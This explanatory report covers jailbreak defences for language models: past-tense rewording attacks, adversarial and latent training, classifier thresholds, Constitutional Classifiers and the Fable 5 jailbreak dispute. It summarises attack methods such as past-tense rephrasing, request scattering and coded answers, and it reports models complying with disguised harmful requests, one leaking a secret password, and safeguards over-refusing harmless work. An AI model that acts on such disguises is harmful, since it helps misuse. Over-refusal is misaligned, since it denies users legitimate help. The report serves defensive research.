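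Good–Turing estimates only *u*, the probability that the next attack is of a kind not yet collected, and the estimate is reliable only while the mix of attacks stays stable. The damage could therefore be small or large even when the estimate is low.

### The cost of keeping a collection

Automation has made collecting attacks much less work for people, but it can take a lot of computation. The WildTeaming researchers read about one prompt in 80 and left the rest to GPT-4. One full run of Jailbreak-Zero uses 20,000 prompts for each of 14 policies and generates five answers to each prompt, so a judge has to label 1.4 million answers.

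Labels also need checking. Hu and colleagues had people review 475 answers from closed models that an automated judge had labelled as successful attacks. The reviewers upheld 389 (82%), so relying on the judge alone would have overcounted harmful answers by about a fifth. Harmless examples add to the work because they make up nearly half of WildJailbreak and each needs a helpful answer to train on.

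A collection of known attacks has to keep up with new ones. *ReSI* (2026) describes one way to do this. In each round, the developer runs a set of attack methods against the current model and uses the successful attacks in the next round of safety training. The developer can add new methods and new kinds of harmful request between rounds, but someone has to notice a new technique before it can be added.

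Repeated rounds of red-teaming and repair also bring diminishing returns. *ARES* (2026) reports failures in 63.5% of cases before repair and 4.3% in a second round afterwards. Both rounds used the same red-teaming system, so the drop mainly shows that the repair worked on the kinds of failures that system can find. Many of the remaining cases were ambiguous, and *ARES* argues that training the model to eliminate them would make it refuse many more harmless requests.

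## Does training against attacks protect a model from new ones?

A developer can collect an attack only after somebody has invented it, so training is far more useful if a model that learns to refuse some attacks also refuses others it has never seen. Models do this to some extent. For example, safety training tends to carry over from one language to another, but it carries over poorly when a request is rephrased in a different tense.

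### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. They tried up to 20 rephrasings per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one answer unsafe. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. The future tense worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because models treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about plans.

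The judge may have inflated these figures. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 20 such answers about 46% of the time. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the past-tense study's judging method, with a smaller model as judge, on 330 answers without an obvious refusal. Only 40% of the answers judged successful gave the attacker a complete answer. But the main finding doesn't depend on allowing 20 attempts, since a single rephrasing succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. With a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, the 20-attempt success rate was still 65%.

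Under that stricter judge, an older attack that adds a machine-generated string of characters to the request succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of the time on the newer GPT-4o. Rewriting the request in the past tense also succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rate rose to 65% on GPT-4o.

Once developers know about the past-tense attack, they can train a model against it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They included ordinary conversations in the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

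| Share of refusals in the training data | Success of past-tense requests | Refusals of harmless requests on similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every version used the same 394 refusals, so only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,000 in the 2% version to about 900 in the 30% version. Closing the gap completely raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 3% to at least 22%. More ordinary conversations, or harmless questions about history, might have closed the gap with fewer refusals of harmless requests.

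Some later models were still vulnerable to past-tense requests. OpenAI's o1-preview, released soon after the paper, reasons about a request before answering. Past-tense requests succeeded on it 78% of the time, though many of the answers were too general to be very useful. More than a year after the paper appeared, OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's on 60 forbidden questions with about 20 disguises each. Of these disguises, the past tense worked best on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It worked even more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mostly resisted it. Some of these failures look mild. In one, the Claude models listed historical methods of promoting racism, such as segregation laws and propaganda, which any history textbook covers.

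### Training against attacks that change with the model

Adversarial training tries to find such gaps before attackers do. A program called the attack generator searches for prompts that defeat the model in its current state, and the developer trains the model to refuse them. The objective is

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max { *L*(θ, *a*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) : *a* in *A* }

θ stands for the model's parameters, *x*ᵢ for a harmful request, *y*ᵢ for the refusal the model should give, and *A* for the set of attacks the generator can produce. The loss *L* is high when the model is unlikely to refuse. The inner maximisation finds the attack that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to lower the loss under that attack.

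Suppose the generator can disguise a request in three ways, and the model refuses these disguises 99%, 90% and 20% of the time. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusal, the losses are 0.01, 0.11 and 1.61, so training concentrates on the third disguise. Once the model refuses it 95% of the time, the loss for that disguise is 0.05, and training shifts to the second, which has a loss of 0.11.

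*HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, introduced a version of this training called R2D2. R2D2 uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model begin a harmful answer. Building one of these attacks from scratch takes about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them during training.

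Each round starts with eight attacks drawn at random from the pool. The generator takes five search steps on each to raise the probability *p* that the current model will begin the harmful answer. The program then computes three losses. The first, −ln(1 − *p*), falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so reducing it makes the harmful answer less likely. The second is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability of a fixed refusal, so reducing it makes that refusal more likely. The third comes from ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful. The program updates the model to reduce the sum of the three losses, and the next round attacks the updated model. Every 50 rounds, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

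### What the generator leaves out

The maximum in the objective covers only the attacks in *A*. The model may still resist a technique outside *A*, but training does not measure or reward that resistance. Even within *A*, a short search may miss the most damaging attack. A model can therefore reach a very low training loss and still have large gaps in its defenses.

R2D2's results fit this account. The kind of attack used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with about 30% against the next most robust models, two versions of Llama 2. The training also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the comparison, but the improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently, including two in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. *HarmBench* concludes that developers may need to train against several diverse attacks.

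Past-tense requests are also ordinary prose, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested them on R2D2, an adversarially trained model. The success rate rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% for past-tense ones, the highest of the eight models in their main comparison. By the stricter judge's count it was 56%, lower than for GPT-4o. Adversarial training clearly left the model vulnerable to past-tense requests, but it may have helped a little, or not at all, since they didn't test the same model without it.

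### Attacking the activations instead of the words

A prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing its internal activations. Latent adversarial training changes those activations directly. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues started with a harmful request and the activations *h* that it produces in the model. They added a change δ of limited size, chosen to make a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. They then trained the model to refuse even when its activations are *h* + δ.

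An attacker that changes a model's activations can use the gradient to calculate a useful change, because activations are continuous numbers. R2D2 has to search through discrete pieces of text instead. Training against changes to the activations also doesn't require a list of ways to disguise harmful requests. If different jailbreaks push the activations in similar directions, training against those directions could protect against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

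Sheshadri and colleagues combined the method with ordinary refusal training and with similar changes to the model's input layer. These are their results on Llama-3 8B:

| Attack | Success on the original model | Success after refusal training alone | Success after the combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
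| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for trigger words | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-guided search for a string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a searched string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The latent training used none of these attacks, so the results are good evidence that it can generalise across techniques. Refusal training alone eliminated successful direct requests but seemed to make the model easier to defeat by rewriting the request. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automated judge flagged were harmless, so the true success rates may all be lower. They also found, with some difficulty, handwritten prompts that broke the finished model.

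A later paper, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), questions whether the simulated attacks are varied enough. It points out that most versions of latent training steer the model towards a fixed harmful answer. Another version subtracts the average activations on harmful requests from the average on harmless ones and shifts the model's activations in that direction. This stops the model from refusing but tends to produce only plain compliance. Both methods train the model against one kind of failure at a time.

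Chen and colleagues instead search for several changes at once. They apply each change in an early layer, average its effect on a later layer over many harmful requests, and make each average a column of a matrix. Then they maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm is large when the columns are long and point in different directions, so the search favours changes whose effects are strong and different from one another. For example, two changes with effects of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if the effects are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

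Researchers report that certain changes to a model's activations draw out a wider variety of harmful answers and that training against these changes makes the model more robust to jailbreaks. But varied answers don't guarantee varied attacks. Ten changes could produce ten kinds of harmful answer, such as a story or a program, while all getting past refusal in the same way. A model trained against all ten could still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that gets past refusal in another way.

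### Disrupting harmful representations

Circuit breakers don't need simulated attacks. The developer runs harmful text through the model and trains the model so that its activations on that text no longer resemble the original model's, while its activations on harmless text stay close to the original. If this works, the model can't continue a harmful answer coherently, whichever attack got it to start. The protection depends on the variety of harmful content in the training data rather than the variety of attacks.

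Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, compared their own method with others, including circuit breakers, which date from 2024. Against the gradient-guided string attack on a standard set of requests, circuit breakers cut the success rate from 11.5% to 4.8% on Llama 2 and from 9.0% to 3.7% on Llama 3. On a harder test that Wang and colleagues assembled, with 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods, circuit breakers cut the rate from 21.2% to 11.2% on Llama 2, but only from 16.4% to 14.8% on Llama 3. The researchers were promoting a competing method and may not have tuned circuit breakers as carefully as their own.

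Their method, JPU, also generates attacks during training. It starts with 200 jailbreak templates, keeps those that the current model fails to refuse, and makes variations on them. It then traces which connections inside the model carry the jailbreak towards a compliant answer, and retrains those connections so that the model refuses. On the mixed test, JPU reduced the attack success rate to 4.4% on Llama 2 and 12.2% on Llama 3. The test favours JPU somewhat, because its training attacks and the test use harmful requests from the same set of 50.

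Wang and colleagues tested six defences on Llama 3 against a mixture of attack methods. None reduced the number of successful attacks by much more than a quarter, though all six did much better against individual methods.

### Learning the operations behind attacks

If jailbreaks consist of a limited number of basic operations, a model that learns to recognise these operations might also detect new combinations of them. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, extracted 21 operations from 13 jailbreak techniques, such as replacing words or translating the request. They trained models to look at the whole prompt, check any suspicious passages for these operations, and work out what the user really wants before responding.

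Training on worked examples taught the model the 21 known operations. Pu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and receives rewards for good ones. The model earns one point for a correct result, one for consistent reasoning, and a bonus for proposing an operation that isn't on the list. The bonus is larger when the model was less certain of the words it chose, which encourages it to explore.

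The tests used three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After the training, attacks built from the known operations succeeded at most 1% of the time. Four other types of attack, which use operations outside the list, succeeded 1.9% to 6.3% of the time, compared with 45% to 94% without a defence. This is a large improvement on attacks the training didn't cover, but the gain over SafeDecoding, an older defence that steers the model's choice of words as it writes, is smaller. With SafeDecoding, the same four attacks succeeded 4.6% to 11.2% of the time.

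The reward for exploring seems to matter. With training on worked examples alone, the four unfamiliar attacks still succeeded 13% to 33% of the time on the smaller Qwen model. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this to between 8% and 22%. For the complete method, the paper's breakdown repeats its Llama figures, apparently by mistake. The main results for this Qwen model show rates of 2.5% to 6.3%, which support the same conclusion.

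Pu and colleagues also varied which attacks supplied the operations, training the model on two or three of five jailbreak methods and testing it on the rest. Transfer was strongest after training on two methods that place a request inside a scenario or a programming task, which is similar to how one of the held-out methods hides its request. Transfer was weaker after training on a method that rewrites requests in conversation and one that scrambles the order of the text, which have little in common with the held-out methods. They suggest that the deeper structure of an attack transfers, so attacks that look different can still count as similar.

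### Reasoning about the rules

Developers can also train a model on the text of their safety rules and have it reason about how the rules apply before it answers. In principle, a model that understands why a request is forbidden should recognise it however it is worded. OpenAI trained its o1 models this way, but rewording harmful requests in the past tense could still get them to comply. In their reasoning summaries, the models often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, then treated the historical framing as a reason to answer.

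The newer o3 did better, and OpenAI's 2025 tests found reasoning models generally harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But o3 also differs from those models in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. OpenAI ran a cleaner test on Anthropic's models by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. It told each model to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away the solution, then tried to persuade it to reveal the solution. The Claude models resisted better with reasoning switched off.

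A model can also reason correctly and still fail. In another test, Claude Opus 4 was given a password to keep secret. It recognised the user's message as an attempt to extract the password and decided not to comply, but then revealed the password in its reply while explaining that the user's message didn't match it.

Training a model to reason about safety can help much less than Pu and colleagues' results for their own method suggest. They compared it with two other methods that train models to reason about safety, R2D and STAIR. The four unfamiliar attacks succeeded 7% to 38% of the time against R2D and 31% to 53% against STAIR. Pu and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the content of the reasoning matters. They teach a model to look for the ways attackers disguise requests, which is more specific than teaching it to think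 about safety.

### General protection or the generator's habits?

Some of the protection clearly extends beyond the attacks used in training. R2D2 helped against every attack in its comparison, and latent training helped against attacks it never simulated. Training on varied collected attacks has also given some protection against attacks outside the collection. Models should not gain this wider protection if they learn only the patterns in the generator's attacks.

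But protection weakens as attacks become less like those in training. R2D2 helped less against rewritten prose than against strings found by search, and Pu and colleagues found weaker transfer between operations with little in common. A burst of variants of a known technique should therefore be much less dangerous to a trained model than a single technique with an unfamiliar mechanism. However, developers can't measure how unfamiliar the next technique will be.

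A model can also appear to generalise because it now refuses more requests of every kind. When GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense harmful requests, it also began refusing harmless ones, and a model like that would probably block some new attacks by accident. The evidence for latent training is more convincing here, since the trained Llama 3 still complied with 99.8% of ordinary requests. Those requests resembled the harmful ones in style, but they may still have been easier to recognise as harmless than a real user's borderline questions.

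Tests of newer models don't settle the question either. Huang and colleagues tried 11 published jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. This could be because safety training has become more general, or because developers had time to train against those jailbreaks. Some small models also did well only because they couldn't follow complicated instructions well enough to give the attacker a useful answer.

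Protection can also weaken from one version to the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive message, with no chance to revise it, jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in 0.4% of attempts and its successor, Fable 5.1, in 7.6%. The success rate of an adaptive search, which tries many versions of a prompt, rose from 5.0% to 8.8%. The study doesn't establish why protection weakened. A developer who retested only with the adaptive search would have missed most of the change.

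Nearly all the favourable results for training come from tests against attacks that researchers chose in advance. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested published defences, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded far more often. Low success rates for four or six fixed attacks are therefore a reason to use a training method, but they do not reliably predict how often a determined attacker will succeed.

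### What the training costs

How much computation training takes depends mostly on how the generator works. Sheshadri and colleagues counted each method's forward and backward passes through the model during training. Their combined method needed 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. The difference in processor hours was smaller because R2D2 can process many attacks in parallel, but it still used about 36 times as many hours as the combined method.

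R2D2 would have been slower still without its pool of stored attacks. It updated eight attacks in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 4,000 updates. Building 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take about 1,330 processor hours. The whole training run took 128 processor hours (16 hours on eight processors). That is manageable for a model with seven billion parameters, but larger models need more computing time, and developers who repeat the training for each new version need that time again.

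Training can also make a model less capable. The combined latent training lowered Llama 3's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%. A model trained with R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model trained without it. These losses are small, but they would affect every user, including the great majority who never attempt a jailbreak.

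Needless refusals vary much more between methods. Fixing the past-tense gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo increased them sharply. But on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, Pu and colleagues' training reduced refusals from 11.9% to 6.9% on Llama and from 15.1% to 8.2% on the smaller Qwen model. STAIR reduced them further, to about 6% on both, although it gave much weaker protection against jailbreaks. A model can discover that a suspicious request is harmless if it has learned to examine the request rather than refuse a certain phrasing.

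But reasoning makes every answer slower. Pu and colleagues report that their method increases generation time by 12% to 18%, STAIR by 24% to 30%, and R2D by 53% to 91%. They measured the average time per token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. This may understate the delay, because a model that reasons first also generates more tokens before the user gets an answer.

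## What does a safety margin buy, and what does it cost?

A safety margin lowers the score at which a classifier blocks a request, in the hope of catching some unseen attacks that score between the new threshold and the old one. It doesn't improve the classifier's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the aim of training.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives every request a score for how harmful it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold *t*. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve (a normal distribution) around 0, and those of harmful requests form one around 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the scores in each group lie within 1 of the group's average. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and *m* is the average score of harmful requests, then

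false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

miss rate = Φ(*t* − *m*)

With the threshold at 2, halfway between the averages, the classifier blocks 2.3% of harmless requests and misses 2.3% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts misses to 0.1% but raises false positives to 15.9%. As long as attackers stick to familiar techniques, the lower threshold isn't worthwhile, because misses were already rare.

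The margin becomes more useful when a new technique makes harmful requests look more innocent and so lowers their scores:

| Drop in harmful scores | Misses with threshold at 2 | Misses with threshold at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |

The lower threshold stops 24 more attacks per hundred when scores drop by 1.5, and 38 more when they drop by 2.5, the largest possible gain. With a drop of 4, harmful requests get the same scores as harmless ones. The classifier then blocks 15.9% of both, which is no better than blocking at random.

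Techniques that share a mechanism probably exploit the same gap in the classifier's training, so they should lower its scores by similar amounts. A margin wide enough for one should therefore help against the others. Suppose an attacker tries ten related techniques that each lower scores by 1.5. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 97.5% with the threshold at 2 and 50% with the threshold at 1. If all ten succeed or fail together, the chances are the same as for a single attempt, 31% and 6.7%. But if the shared mechanism hides the harm completely, the margin does little against any of them. The developer has to set the threshold without knowing which kind of burst will come.

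The number of harmless requests blocked for each attack stopped also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and all of them use the technique that lowers scores by 1.5. Moving the threshold from 2 to 1 stops about 24 more attacks and blocks about 136,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 5,600 for each attack stopped. Blocking that many might be reasonable to keep a model from helping someone make a pathogen, but it would be absurd to keep a model from writing insults.

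Real scores may not form bell curves, and a small change to a threshold can have an abrupt effect, as it did on the jailbreak family whose prompts scored just below Tehabsim and colleagues' cut-off. Developers can also improve the classifier itself so that it separates harmful and harmless scores more widely and makes fewer errors of both kinds. Anthropic has tried both approaches.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

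*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train classifiers without first collecting thousands of real attacks. The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes how to produce certain toxic agents, while permitted content includes school chemistry and how household cleaners work.

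A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. If a new kind of misuse turns up, they can edit the rules and generate fresh training data. Leaving out the data generated from the permitted list made the classifiers much worse at catching attacks for a given number of false positives.

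The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for each report. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers raised the standard to the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five.

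The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. In the worked example, blocking the same share of harmless requests would require a threshold of about 0.15, and an attack that looked completely harmless would still get through 56% of the time.

They then trained better classifiers on a larger permitted list and more varied disguises. For chemical weapons, the new version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a test of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The test is directly relevant to new techniques because the attempts used jailbreak methods and disguises that were absent from the training data. Some were entirely new, and some were designed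 to target models with classifiers. However, the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, so the classifiers may do somewhat worse against attacks from elsewhere.

The paper's headline figures describe two different systems. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, whereas the 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a later system. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, refusals were about 1.74% of traffic. They replayed some of the old attacks against that version and it stopped more of them than the prototype had, but they note that nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

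The average refusal rate also hides differences among users. A safeguard that adds few refusals across all traffic could still be a serious nuisance to a working chemist. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model already refused.

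### A cheaper successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through innocuous text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless when the classifier checked the answer without the question. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of GPQA questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so the harmful answers they produced were probably less useful too. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

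The researchers built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it and passed on only the exchanges that the cheaper one flagged.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which costs almost nothing because it reuses the model's own activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

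final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred exchanges flagged by the probe end in a refusal. The probe can therefore have a very wide margin without annoying many people, because most of its false positives only use some extra computation. Combining the two scores also helps, because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers.

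In the comparison below, a jailbreak is serious if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found by red-teamers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
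| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

If the older design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their rebuilt copy of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier.

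The jailbreak counts are small too. At the older design's rate, red-teamers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, but they found one. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties during testing.

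Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. They had also found none for the previous version, which used two classifiers in sequence. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. They might well have found one for the final system too.

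### A wider margin for Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 would send certain requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, including some about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

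For cybersecurity, Anthropic intends the classifiers to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware. It also intends them to block work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as penetration testing and developing exploits, which are programs or methods that take advantage of a software flaw. The safety margin consists largely of less risky tasks, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction. It wants to allow ordinary debugging and secure coding, so it counts any block there as a false positive.

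Anthropic says this margin was much larger than in any of its earlier launches, and that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before release. It gives no false-positive rate. In its statement after the suspension, Anthropic presented users' complaints that the safeguards were overly broad as a sign of strength. But a wide margin annoys people whether or not it stops attacks, so the complaints are better evidence of inconvenience to users than of protection.

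When a classifier blocks a harmless request by mistake, sending the request to another model harms the user less than refusing outright, because the user still gets an answer. Rerouting also lets an attacker see which attempts the classifier caught.

The diversions also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The size of that drop may depend heavily on how testers score questions that Fable 5 doesn't answer itself. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the success rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8. Part of the difference may be because the diverted tasks were harder. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

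### Three days on the market

Fable 5 was publicly available for about three days. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

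Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

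*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted because it believed the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, had dismissed the finding as isolated, and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

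### What had Amazon found?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that evening, calls the finding a narrow potential jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

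In its fuller account of 30 June, Anthropic adds that Fable 5 in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them could do the same. It concludes that the technique reached only into the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

That conclusion fits the bug-finding better than the exploit code. Under the categories Anthropic published after the relaunch, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, but the classifiers are supposed to block exploit development. By those categories, the attack went beyond the margin at least once. It may still have given attackers nothing new, if weaker models could do the same. The severity scale that Anthropic has since drafted for cyber jailbreaks also starts from what an output would add to an attacker's abilities.

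Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. She said the researchers found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that AI models need to help defenders in this way. She was criticising the government, but her argument also counts against a wide safety margin, which blocks some of the same questions.

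A wide margin probably also makes disputes like this more likely. When a developer blocks a larger number of harmless requests, people will more often get past the block and obtain something harmless. The developer can say that the margin worked as intended, because the attacker never reached the dangerous material, while an outsider sees a published safeguard failing within days. Both descriptions can be true, and a government whose only evidence is a demonstration can't easily tell how much further the same technique would reach.

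### Back with a new classifier

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which interrupts programmers' work, but it gives no figure for the increase.

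The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks related techniques either, which would matter more in a burst. It also doesn't show whether the classifier got worse at catching other attacks, as Tehabsim and colleagues' detector did after a targeted fix.

The main outside support for the safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the government to pull the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was less specific in a public post that Gold quotes, writing that the department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. FAR.AI, which had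 no part in the dispute, also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its July tests, although it used only fixed attacks.

The approval came with conditions. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Lutnick says Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

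A safety margin doesn't protect the developer from every consequence of a breach. Even if Anthropic is right that the attack reached nothing dangerous, its customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5's margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all requests at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) explains why. The company's assessments had found that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work are also hard to tell apart in biology. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it chose to release Fable 5 to everyone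 else sooner, even though this would frustrate biologists.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In its tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People should notice the change mostly when they ask everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks.

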